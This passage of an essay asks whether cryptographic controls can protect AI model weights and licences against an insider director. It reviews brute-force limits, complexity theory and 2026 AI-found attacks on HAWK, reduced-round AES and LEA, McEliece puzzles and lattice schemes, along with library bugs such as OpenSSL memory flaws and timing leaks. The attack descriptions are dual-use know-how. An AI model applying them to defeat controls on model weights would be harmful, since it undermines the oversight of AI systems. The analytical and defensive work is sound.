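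This seems too pessimistic, because testing a key takes many more operations than counting it. *GPG's vulnerability to brute force*, a discussion among users of an encryption program, contains an informal estimate of 10^22 joules, or about 20 years of world energy production. Goucher's assumptions imply roughly 3,000 times as much energy, and no director could pay for either amount.

Counting to 2^256 would take about 3 × 10^56 joules. The sun gives off 1.2 × 10^34 joules a year, so its total output over a lifetime of about ten billion years would be too small by a factor of more than a trillion. Schneier (1996), in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, assumed a computer as cold as interstellar space and still found that a supernova could supply only enough energy to run a 219-bit counter through all its values. He wrote that brute force on 256-bit keys would be infeasible until computers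 are "built from something other than matter and occupy something other ..."

Ian, a contributor to the same mailing list as Goucher, pointed out a gap in this argument in reply to a reader of Schneier. Landauer's limit applies to erasing information. A reversible computer, one that could run every step backwards, need not erase anything, so the limit doesn't apply to it. It would still be subject to Bremermann's limit, a much looser bound on how fast a given mass can compute. On Goucher's reading, that bound rules out brute force on a 512-bit key but not on a 256-bit one. The energy argument is therefore not a proof, though nobody is close to building a reversible computer that would defeat it.

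Grover's algorithm, a search method for quantum computers, can find one key among N in about √N steps, which cuts a search of 2^128 keys to about 2^64 steps. Filippo Valsorda, who works on the Go programming language's cryptography packages, points to old proofs that the algorithm is optimal and that its speed-up parallelizes poorly, so a million quantum computers sharing the search would finish only a thousand times sooner. For this reason, he considers it unnecessary to require 256-bit keys.

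The optimality proof covers an attacker who can only try keys. An AI system might design chips that search a million times faster, but the search would still take ten million years. To benefit from its intelligence, an attacker would have to find structure in the cipher that makes most of the trials unnecessary.

A cipher with a huge number of possible keys can still be easy to break if an attacker can test parts of the key separately. A simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter with another, has 26! possible keys. Shannon estimated that a machine testing one key every microsecond would need about three trillion years, though the figure should be six trillion because he used half the true value of 26!. Yet people solve these ciphers by hand for fun, because they can test a guess about one letter without guessing the rest. Counting how often each letter appears in a 200-letter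 message cuts the number of possible keys by a factor of about 10^12. If every test halved the remaining keys, about 88 tests would be enough to find the right one.

Shannon concluded that designers must deny attackers such partial tests. Every small piece of the encrypted message should depend on much of the key in a complicated way, and the cipher should spread patterns in the original over long stretches of text. Modern symmetric ciphers do this by mixing the data in repeated rounds. Good hash functions mix data in much the same way, so that nobody can feasibly find altered software with the same fingerprint as the approved version.

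### Problems with a trapdoor

With a symmetric cipher, both sides need the same key before they start. Public-key encryption removes that requirement. A chip can publish one key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to it, and keep the matching private key secret. This requires an operation that is easy to do but hard to undo without knowing a secret called the trapdoor.

In RSA, the best-known example, the public key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who knows the primes can work out the private key. Attackers can also use the mathematical structure that makes this trapdoor possible. A naive search for the factors of a 129-digit number could mean trying around 10^64 divisors. The team that factored one in 1994 needed 5,000 mips-years of computing by Schneier's account, or roughly 10^17 instructions, because mathematical ideas had removed nearly all the work. Such shortcuts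 are why an RSA key needs about 3,000 bits to match the security of a 128-bit AES key.

Like Rivest, the mathematician Richard Guy underestimated such progress. Schneier quotes him as writing in 1976 that he would be surprised if anyone regularly factored 80-digit numbers of no special form before the end of the century.

### Why nobody can prove that shortcuts don't exist

A key is easy to check by trying it. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if someone can quickly check the evidence for a yes, and in the class P if a computer can quickly find the answer. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Whether P equals NP is the most famous open question in computer science, and Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* noted that it was still open in December 2026.

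*Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (Kabanets and Andrews, 2011) explains that if P and NP are equal, anyone can efficiently reverse any function that is efficient to compute. Encrypting a known message under an unknown key is such a function, and reversing it gives the key. So a general proof that ciphers with short keys can be secure would also prove that P and NP differ, which no one has proved.

Such a proof is difficult because it has to cover every possible method of attack, including methods nobody has imagined. Shannon recognized that a designer must be sure "no method whatever" will break a system easily, and that many ciphers built to resist all known attacks had fallen to new ones. Ruling out a better solution can be much harder than finding a good one. Eurasia Review reports that Keld Helsgaun found a short route through 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003, and that proving no route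 was shorter took another 14 months and a total of about 85 years of processor time. A security proof has to cover all possible algorithms, rather than the possible routes on one map.

Published attempts have failed on this point. One recent paper claimed to show that SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be met at once, requires nearly exhaustive search. Allender and Williams (2025) replied in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* that the argument makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible SAT algorithms.

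Mathematicians can prove far less than cryptographers need. Until late 2026, the known lower bounds on the size of general circuits for tasks such as spotting a duplicate in a list were only proportional to the length of the input. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that two researchers found a slightly stronger bound in a long OpenAI paper, though independent specialists have yet to confirm it. The result would be a major advance in the field but still far from a proof that some task takes 2^128 steps.

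Proving that P and NP differ wouldn't settle the matter either. It would show only that some NP problems are hard in the worst case, meaning that every fast method fails on at least some inputs. Cryptographers need average-case hardness, meaning that when a chip generates a key at random, the resulting problem is almost certainly hard. A problem with a few hard instances among billions of easy ones doesn't meet that requirement.

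### Five possible worlds

In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds consistent with what mathematicians knew. They differ in whether hard problems exist and whether anyone can put them to use. He explained them with a fictional Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young Gauss with problems he can't solve, but must be able to show the class the answers afterwards. A company similarly needs problems that its key holders can solve and its director cannot.

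| World | What is true in it | What would be left of a control |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP, or nearly enough, so solutions that are easy to check are easy to find | Secret sharing, one-time pads and physical barriers |
| Heuristica | Hard problems exist, but finding one takes about as long as solving it | In practice, the same |
| Pessiland | Anyone can generate hard problems, but not together with their solutions | The same |
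| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but strangers can't agree on a secret in public | Also encrypted weights, software fingerprints and signed licences |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption is possible | Everything the main proposals need |

Impagliazzo wrote that in Algorithmica there would be no way to tell people or computers apart by information alone. An off-switch would accept forged licences, so the company would have to rely on a physical measurement of whoever was at the controls, with tamper-proof wiring from the sensor to the chip. Defenders would also benefit, because computers could find the proof of any theorem in about the time it takes to write the proof down. Programmers could then easily prove their code correct wherever a short proof existed.

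Heuristica is little better, because attackers will usually spend far more effort on a system than its legitimate users will. In Pessiland, Grouse can set problems that neither Gauss nor Grouse himself can solve.

The most important boundary for a control is between Minicrypt and Cryptomania. A one-way function is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse on almost all its outputs. If such functions exist, so do secure symmetric ciphers and signatures. A chip in Minicrypt could therefore still check the board's licences, but a key-release service could not securely send the weights key over a network to a chip with which it shares no secret. The manufacturer would have to put a secret key into each chip and give the service a copy. The director could then try to steal the list of copies, or a careless administrator could leak it.

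Impagliazzo thought the real world looked most like Cryptomania, but he called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". All the public-key systems then believed secure were variants of a few schemes based on factoring and the related problem of discrete logarithms. Cryptographers now have other candidates, including schemes based on lattices, but they have not proved any of them secure. To show that we live in Minicrypt, someone would have to prove that one-way functions exist and find a way to break every possible method of agreeing on a secret in public. Impagliazzo did not see how anyone could start on the second.

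Quanta Magazine reports a proof that one-way functions exist if and only if a certain version of Kolmogorov complexity is hard to compute. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Cryptographers can now concentrate on that one problem instead of examining candidate functions one by one, but they still don't know whether it is hard.

The five worlds are also less precise than a security engineer would want, because Impagliazzo deliberately ignored exact running times. An algorithm can count as efficient in theory and still be far too slow to run. AES keys have a fixed length, so even a proof that P equals NP might not help the director decrypt the weights.

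### How far to trust a record of failure

Matthew Green trusts symmetric ciphers mostly because of how people design them. Designers can choose operations that are quick to apply but very messy to untangle, and the result needs no tidy mathematical description. Green doubts that many more hours of intelligent work alone will change this. If AI does make real progress against ciphers, he hopes it will also help designers strengthen them. AES has been a standard since 2001 and has survived public attacks and extensive unpublished testing by the US National Security Agency.

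Designers of public-key schemes have much less freedom, because they need an object that is easy to compute with, is hard to reverse, and has a trapdoor. People have found only a handful of such objects. Green thinks too few researchers have studied even the older ones, such as RSA, for anyone to be certain that no better attack exists. He is more worried about newer areas such as lattices and error-correcting codes.

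A sceptic can use Green's point about effort against symmetric ciphers too, since an AI system could soon put more work into AES than everyone who has tried to break it. Long records of failure sometimes end abruptly. In November 2026, thezvi reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* an AI-assisted proof, checked in the formal language Lean, of a conjecture that mathematicians had tried to prove for some 150 years. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035.

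I would not read too much into that case, since proving something most mathematicians believed is different from finding a shortcut that most cryptographers think doesn't exist. A closer parallel is the claim by OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 to have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old conjecture about how slow certain searches must be. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* notes that this would not directly break existing encryption.

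AI Frontiers suggests a more specific reason to distrust public-key schemes: any mathematical structure that lets strangers agree on a secret may also let an eavesdropper work it out, in which case we live in Minicrypt. This is speculation based on a run of failed schemes, and it is weakened by the fact that others have survived. But it would explain why public-key proposals keep breaking, and symmetric ciphers would be unaffected.

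Green's ranking also has some support that doesn't depend on anyone's track record. Impagliazzo points out that any secure way of agreeing on a secret in public implies that one-way functions exist, and secure symmetric ciphers can be built from those. So if public-key encryption is secure, some symmetric cipher must be too. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this cipher is AES, which could have its own flaw, but adding a safety margin to AES takes little extra computation. With a 256-bit key, it runs 14 rounds instead of the 10 used with a 128-bit key, about 40% more work, and an attack that halved its security level would still leave the director with 2^128 steps to do.

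## What AI systems have done to cryptographic algorithms

Until 2026, humans had made nearly all the failed attempts to break the standard algorithms. That year, AI systems found a serious weakness in a signature scheme NIST was considering as a standard, improved the best attacks on weakened versions of several ciphers, and produced two theoretical results that surprised specialists. No widely used algorithm has been broken, so the record of failed attacks on these algorithms now includes attempts by AI.

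### A hidden symmetry in HAWK

HAWK, the quantum-resistant signature scheme that Anthropic attacked in July, is fast, has signatures of only 555 bytes, and needs only whole-number arithmetic, so it might have suited a small circuit that checks licences. In May 2026 NIST advanced nine candidates to the third round of its search for additional signature schemes. The Hacker News (2026) notes that HAWK was the only one based on lattices.

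The problem behind HAWK is like recovering a square grid of points after someone has rotated it and described it by arrows between distant points. Anyone can read the description, but only the signer knows the rotation that turns it back into the plain grid. An attacker could easily find that rotation in two dimensions, but nobody knew a fast way to do it in the hundreds of dimensions HAWK uses.

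An automorphism is a movement that carries a lattice onto itself, as a quarter turn does with a square grid. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had proved that an attacker who found an automorphism beyond the obvious ones could recover the key by finding a short vector in a lattice of about half the original dimension. They left open whether anyone could find such an automorphism, and said that HAWK was unaffected at the time.

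Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public, found it. According to Saarinen, the attack combines two well-known symmetries of the number system underlying HAWK, and the missing automorphism then appears as the shortest vector in a lattice that anyone can construct. Two published techniques, one of them van Gent and Pulles's, complete the attack.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack on HAWK-256, a small version that the designers offered as a target. Cryptographers had expected key recovery to take about 2^64 steps. The new attack takes 2^38, which is 67 million times fewer, and the code runs in a few hours. The work still grows exponentially with the key size, so the versions proposed for real use, HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, remain impractical to attack. The designers withdrew HAWK rather than double the key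 size, which would have restored the lost security but left HAWK not much more efficient than its rivals.

The search took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Several copies of the model worked in parallel and exchanged messages. One rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another pursued it and made it work. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

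The attack that Ling and his colleagues had proposed in June was more alarming, because it would have run in polynomial time and larger keys would have offered little protection. The attack repeats a series of steps until one attempt succeeds, so its speed depends on how often that happens. Saarinen built it with AI models in two days, using perhaps a few hundred prompts. It succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts in dimension 8 and in none of 51 attempts in dimension 16. Between those dimensions, a quantity that governs the number of repetitions rose from 242 to 87,330. At that rate of growth, the method would be useless against any real key.

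### Ciphers with rounds removed

Researchers attack versions of AES and similar ciphers that have fewer rounds of mixing, to see how much security margin the full versions have. Anthropic reports three notable results of this kind.

| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Best earlier attack | Attack found by Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 | 2^105 chosen plaintexts | The same number of plaintexts, with 200 to 800 times less work |
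| LEA | 13 of 24 | 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 work | Fewer than 2^30 plaintexts, and under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 | More than 2^70 pairs of plaintexts and 2^90 decryptions | Practical key recovery |

The AES attack assumes that the attacker can choose texts and see them encrypted under the secret key. It is a meet-in-the-middle attack, a type that saves time by looking values up in a huge stored table of intermediate calculations. At one stage, the best earlier attack had to look up each of 256 possible values. Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint that comes out the same whichever of the 256 values is correct, so one lookup is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but other improvements made up for part of that.

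The attack is still impractical. Matthew Green, on his blog Cryptography Engineering, estimates that it needs 2^89 cipher operations in addition to the 2^105 chosen plaintexts. A machine that encrypted a billion billion plaintexts a second would take about 1.3 million years to prepare them. A director who copied the encrypted weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would have only about 2^33 blocks of encrypted data, and she would not have chosen the plaintext for any of them. The full cipher also has three more rounds than the version attacked. Green calls the result a modest improvement on work from 2013 and doubts whether the speed-up is real, since nobody can run the attack to measure it.

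The way Anthropic found this result may matter more than the result itself. Claude ended the first runs by reporting that the cipher was too well studied to contain anything easy. A researcher then sent it a few short messages, offering no cryptographic ideas and mostly insisting on new attacks worth publishing. Three days later, Claude had found the fingerprint. It produced about a billion tokens (word fragments) in all, again for around $100,000.

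The nominal gain is far larger against LEA, a cipher for low-power devices that is part of an international standard. A previously infeasible attack now takes less than an hour, but it breaks no more rounds than the earlier attack and leaves eleven unbroken. Anthropic had not published the details when it announced the result, and said that some keys were harder to recover than others. It also reported gains of less than tenfold against the cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1.

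These successes all come from one company, which chose the targets and decided what to report. Anthropic and academics at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin have built CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers that anyone can use to test a model. The announcement gives no scores. Regular results would be useful because they would record which ciphers models failed to break as well as which they broke.

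### The McEliece puzzles

McEliece encryption relies on error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a damaged message. The private key describes a code that is easy to correct, and the public key is a scrambled version of it that looks like any other code. One variant, Classic McEliece, became an international standard in 2026. It is among the main alternatives to lattice-based encryption, so an attack on it would leave designers with fewer options.

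In 2023 and 2024 the Technology Innovation Institute, in the United Arab Emirates, offered prizes for recovering McEliece keys of various sizes. The hardest puzzle solved before the deadline was TII-83. Saarinen has since solved five harder ones, up to TII-252, with a method discovered in his experiments with AI. Three took between 3 and 6.5 minutes on a laptop. The other two, TII-129 and TII-213, took several hours on a server.

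The easier-looking puzzles took longer because the labels give the number of steps in a crude brute-force search, so TII-252 never had 252-bit security in the usual sense. Earlier researchers had found how to extract from the public key a family of matrices that conceals a few secret directions. Saarinen's method finds those directions by solving linear equations instead of searching, but it only works for some parameters. He presents the records as evidence about the puzzles, not about Classic McEliece.

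Several other attacks on this family appeared in 2026, and most would need more than 2^256 steps at the sizes the standard uses. The most worrying can tell certain public keys from random data in far less than exponential time. Its inventors also sketched a way to use it to decrypt messages, but they could not test the whole method, and Saarinen has seen no convincing evidence for or against it.

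### A conjecture about how slow search must be

The year's theoretical results concern how attacks scale. 3-SAT is the version of the logic problem SAT in which each condition has three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With n variables, there are 2^n combinations of values to try. Better algorithms had reduced the work, but each extra variable still multiplied it by some constant. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this is unavoidable. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis is that, for some constant ε greater than zero, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem in 2^(εn) steps.

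On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had refuted the hypothesis, and Anthropic presented a refutation of its own at about the same time. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both algorithms as

2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)).

The factor after n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below every fixed ε and the hypothesis fails. But it shrinks extremely slowly. If the constant hidden in the O is 1 and logarithms are to base 2, then with 2^16 variables, log n is 16, log log n is 4, and the factor is 4/4 = 1, so the algorithm is no better than trying every possibility. The factor falls to a half only when n reaches 2^256, which is about one variable for every thousand atoms in the observable universe.

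*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) calculates how large a problem must be before the algorithm beats the best known methods. For general 3-SAT, the threshold was about 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables, which improvements lowered to 2^(8.6 × 10^9). Majdoddin also argues that no algorithm built on the same plan can gain anything below about 2^6000 variables. This is a preprint by one person, written with Claude, and the estimates use only the main term of the cost. However, they would have to be wrong by an enormous margin to matter for cryptography, because the search for an AES key can be translated into a 3-SAT problem with only around 2^15 variables, roughly one for each gate of an encryption circuit.

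OpenAI checked its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of an argument. The Lean version establishes a slightly weaker bound than the paper but still refutes the hypothesis, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are organizing a human review. They warned that taking part "should not be taken as certification" and asked for all the raw data, which OpenAI agreed to publish, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that they are unpaid and signed no secrecy agreement.

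In December, Eurasia Review still described both results as claims, but many specialists are no longer waiting for confirmation. Brunner and colleagues, mostly at MIT, treat the hypothesis as false. Cook (2026) reported on a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH* a month after the first two.

The loss to the field is modest. Hundreds of papers had used the hypothesis to show that other problems are slow to solve. Brunner and colleagues prove that many of those results still hold, with a tiny loss in the exponent, under an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. This assumption rules out only algorithms that take 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps on a formula of length L, for any ε above zero, and the new algorithms are not that fast. They also do not obviously speed up every hard search. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists problems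 for which no faster method follows from them, mostly problems whose solution must form a single connected network.

### A quantum attack on structured lattices

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results from an unreleased research version of Claude. One describes a quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main American standards for encryption and signatures that resist quantum computers. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare, usually alongside an older algorithm.

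Both standards rely on a problem called learning with errors. An attacker sees many linear equations in some secret numbers, but each answer is off by a small random amount. The attacker could find the secret with school algebra if the answers were exact, but the errors turn the problem into one of finding particular points in a lattice with hundreds of dimensions.

In an unstructured lattice, the coefficients of these equations form a large table of unrelated numbers. The standards instead use structured lattices, whose tables are generated from polynomials. One polynomial with 256 coefficients defines a block of 256 × 256 numbers, because each row of the block is a shifted copy of the one above, with some signs changed. This symmetry makes keys smaller and calculations faster, but the attack exploits it.

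The Cryptography Incident Review Group is a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, some of whom had seen the papers two weeks before publication. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that the attack takes n^O(log n) steps when the rank (the number of polynomial components) stays fixed, where n is the number of coefficients in each polynomial. This quasi-polynomial running time grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential.

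This need not matter for the standards, as a made-up comparison shows. With logarithms to base 2, n^(log n) equals 2^((log n)²). Suppose the old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and the new one takes 2^(16 (log n)²).

| n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1024 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^1600 |
| 4,096 | 2^2048 | 2^2304 |
| 16,384 | 2^8192 | 2^3136 |

The new attack wins easily in the last row, but by then both are far beyond any machine. At n = 256, the size in both standards, it is much the slower of the two. The factor 16 is arbitrary, but it is probably kind to the attack. The review group estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of the true cost against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, on assumptions that favour the attacker. (NPR reported the figure as a number of quantum bits, but the group's statement counts operations.)

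The standards also reach their higher security levels by adding components and keeping n at 256. The fast-growing advantage in the table appears only when n grows. Extra components also increase the computation the new attack requires, because the rank appears in the exponent.

The other papers are good news for defenders. Anthropic told the group that it had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. The group found that some of the new results strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices, which it called meaningful evidence for their security. Anthropic also distinguished between structured and unstructured lattices. It still counts ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms, but The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026) quotes it calling the attack "a limited signal that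 weaknesses in structured lattices could be found in the future."

Structured lattices were already a concern before AI was involved. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein points out on his cr.yp.to blog (2026) that a polynomial-time quantum attack breaks Gentry's homomorphic encryption scheme, which made Christiano's box conceivable in 2010, if it uses the same polynomial structure as ML-KEM. Newer schemes for computing on encrypted data rely on different lattice problems, but most also need the structure for speed. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, responded to Anthropic's papers by asking researchers for other foundations for such schemes, at least as a backup.

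The review group expects someone to improve the attack soon but does not know whether the improvements will ever make the standards easier to break. It still advises organizations to keep moving to the new standards and to combine them with schemes based on different mathematics, since a large quantum computer would break the older algorithms with far less effort.

### Known tools or new mathematics

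Green thinks Claude achieved the July results by applying existing tools more thoroughly than people had. The HAWK attack uses no fundamentally new mathematics, and Saarinen notes that HAWK's designers knew most of the ingredients. The AES attack refines a method from 2013, and the McEliece records extend a method that other researchers had published. If AI generally finds attacks this way, the schemes most at risk are those for which many tools exist but few people have had time to try them all. HAWK was clearly one of these, since it dated from 2022 and relied on a fairly new hard problem.

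Anthropic's spending supports this reading. It spent about $100,000 on each of its two main attacks. The attack on HAWK-256 reduced the security level by 26 bits, while the attack on AES reduced it by between eight and ten bits, and only on a version with three rounds missing. One comparison cannot establish a rule, but it fits Green's ranking of symmetric ciphers above public-key schemes.

The autumn's results are harder to attribute to diligence. Specialists had long assumed that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true. One of the independent researchers who reviewed the lattice attack told NPR that "as a theoretical matter this does come as a surprise" (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). In November, OpenAI and Anthropic also published proofs of a 1979 conjecture about which algebraic expressions are hard to compute. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic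 předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* observes that many of these results share one mathematical framework, which suggests the models are developing general methods as well as solving separate problems.

Yudkowsky similarly argues, in a comment that thezvi reproduces, that the methods behind the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. Key recovery is one such task. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told NPR that cryptography was in "a period of enormous volatility".

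None of these theoretical advances has yet made it easier to attack an algorithm at the size people use, and some favour defenders. The 1979 conjecture, for instance, is that a problem is hard. The practical evidence therefore still favours Green's reading, but it covers only a few months, and Green himself sees no limit to what the models can do. He compares working with them to wading in a pond where the floor suddenly drops away, at a line that keeps moving outwards. Anthropic says that within a year its models went from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that years of expert review had missed.

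### Finding attacks faster than people can check them

Mythos Preview took a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. They weren't cryptographers, and spent several hundred hours in all learning the subject, checking the argument and writing it up. Anthropic says checking has taken most of its effort since. Green describes the same difficulty with results models have given him. He writes that models are good at producing real discoveries but better at producing convincing false ones.

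Some attacks are easy to check because they can be run. Anyone can run the HAWK code and see whether it recovers a key, and Anthropic trusts its LEA attack more than its AES attack for the same reason. Attacks that need too much computation to run are harder to check, and they include every result on full-strength algorithms so far. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, says the lattice attack is hard to verify because the machines it needs don't exist.

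Lean helps with these, provided that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. Martin reports that only AI models had compared the two for the lattice papers, and that no independent mathematicians had checked the proofs when Anthropic published them. The review group also used AI models to estimate the resources the attack would need. Its reassurance about ML-KEM therefore depends partly on the kind of system whose work it was assessing, although the estimate is so far beyond what is feasible that even a large error would not change the conclusion.

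Computers can speed up refutation too. In August Daniel Simon claimed a fast quantum algorithm for a problem closely tied to lattices. Within weeks, Bernstein (2026) reported that three other researchers had a computer-checked proof that the computation the algorithm needs grows exponentially. Such quick refutation still depends on someone reading the work. Two researchers noticed an advance on circuit size in a long OpenAI paper, where it was only a step towards a different theorem. OpenAI had not announced the advance, and Fakti reports that it is unclear whether anyone there had seen its importance.

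This backlog hurts defenders more than attackers. A standards body needs to know whether a subtle argument is sound before it abandons an algorithm that millions of machines use. The director doesn't need to understand her attack or prove anything about it, because the attack works if a chip accepts the licence she forged.

An attacker who breaks an algorithm has no reason to publish. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack in June, a month before the public heard. It gave outside cryptographers two weeks with the lattice papers, during which rumours spread that AI had broken RSA, and members of Congress asked for a classified briefing. In both cases, the company that made the discovery wanted to disclose it. The cost was small for a company or a wealthy individual, and the person running the HAWK search was not a specialist. Anyone with similar access to an equally strong model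 could therefore attempt the same in private.

The published results therefore show only the minimum that AI can do to these algorithms, and nobody outside the laboratories can say how much more it can do. Anthropic has asked what researchers should do if a model finds a weakness with immediate consequences, and it has no settled answer. The review group wants the laboratories to report what they tried, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they put into each attempt. Those unpublished failures would then be evidence that the surviving algorithms are strong, but for now the companies decide how much to release.

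## Flaws in cryptographic code and protocols, and proofs that code is correct

An attacker who can't break an algorithm can look for a mistake in the program that runs it. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong et al., 2026) cites a well-known case from 2008. The developers of Debian, a version of Linux, had altered their copy of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and the change made the keys it generated guessable, though the algorithms were as strong as before. AI systems now find mistakes in such libraries that people missed for decades, but they have also made it much cheaper to prove that a program is free of certain kinds of mistakes.

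### How sound algorithms fail in use

Memory errors are the most familiar cause. In C, the language of most older libraries, a program can write past the end of the space it reserved for some data. An attacker who supplies the right input can then crash the program or, in bad cases, make it run the attacker's instructions. *OpenSSL Security Advisory* (Mraz, 2026) describes such a flaw in how OpenSSL reads PKCS#12 files, a common format for storing keys. OpenSSL failed to check some parameters in the file, so a malicious file could make it write past the reserved space. A licence checker faces the same danger, because it has to read a licence before it can verify the signature, and the director can send it as many malformed licences as she likes.

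Programmers also leave out checks that the mathematics requires. Two machines can use X25519 to agree on a secret over an open line, but certain invalid public keys force the result to be zero, which anyone can guess. Both machines should check for zero and reject it. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reports that Cryspen, a maker of cryptographic libraries that the post calls CE Labs, had left this check out.

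Code can go wrong when a number outgrows the fixed space allotted to it. Cryspen's hpke-rs library counted messages in 32 bits. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter silently returned to zero and the library began to repeat nonces. With AES-GCM, a common way of using AES, a repeated nonce lets an attacker recover the key that protects messages against forgery, although it doesn't break AES itself.

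A program can also leak a secret through how long it takes to run. Suppose it compares a 16-byte guess with a secret and stops at the first wrong byte. An attacker who can measure small delays can tell when the first byte is right, then the second, and so on, and needs at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of up to 2^128. Programmers avoid this with constant-time code, which performs the same operations whatever the secret is.

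Constant-time code is awkward to write, which leads to other mistakes. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) found one in code for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme based on unstructured lattices. A function meant to check whether two lists of numbers were equal could accept some lists that differed. FrodoKEM could then return a value that depended on a secret when the check should have failed. Designers worried about structured lattices might well choose FrodoKEM, but its stronger mathematics would not have prevented this bug.

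Other mistakes appear only when requests arrive in an order that the programmer did not foresee. SymCrypt, Microsoft's main cryptographic library, lets a program collect the output of the hash function SHA-3 in several pieces. Ho and colleagues found that if one request stopped partway through an eight-byte block, the next could return some wrong bytes. Programs that collected all their output at once were unaffected. Designers of a licence checker have to consider similar cases, such as a power cut after the chip accepts a licence but before it discards the nonce.

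### What AI tools have found

AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding flaws, began analysing OpenSSL in August 2025. OpenSSL published fixes for twelve flaws in January 2026, and AISLE says its system found all of them. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits the PKCS#12 flaw to two AISLE researchers and also to someone at another firm. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws*, some of the twelve had been in the code since 1998.

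heise's *OpenSSL* notes that OpenSSL rated ten of the twelve flaws as low risks, which attackers could essentially use only to disrupt a service. The most serious could have let an attacker run code remotely. Paganini (2026), in *OpenSSL issued security updates to fix 12 flaws, including Remote Code Execution*, attributes the flaws mainly to memory errors and to faults in reading complicated files and messages. The oldest had survived more than 25 years of expert review.

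The bugs in CIRCL, an experimental library from the network company Cloudflare, matter more for shared command of a model. CIRCL contains threshold signatures, encryption with built-in access rules and other tools that a company would need to build the five directors' arrangement. Chaliasos and Pham (2026) report in *AI meets Cryptography 1* that AI systems found seven bugs in CIRCL, all of which Cloudflare has fixed. They write for zkSecurity, which sells an AI auditor called zkao.

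| Tool in CIRCL | What went wrong | AI's rating | Cloudflare's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold RSA | Rounding errors could give key holders wrong shares | Critical | Low |
| Threshold RSA | The multipliers for combining shares could outgrow their 64-bit storage | High | Medium |
| Proof that two secrets match | The person giving the proof could choose how strict the check was | High | Low |
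| Proof that two secrets match | The code confused positive and negative numbers | High | Low |
| Aggregate signatures | The code did not check that the signed messages differed | Medium | High |
| Public-key encryption with an extra shared key | An attacker could bypass a check on the extra key | Medium | Medium |
| Attribute-based encryption | A one-line mistake broke the access rule | Critical | Critical |

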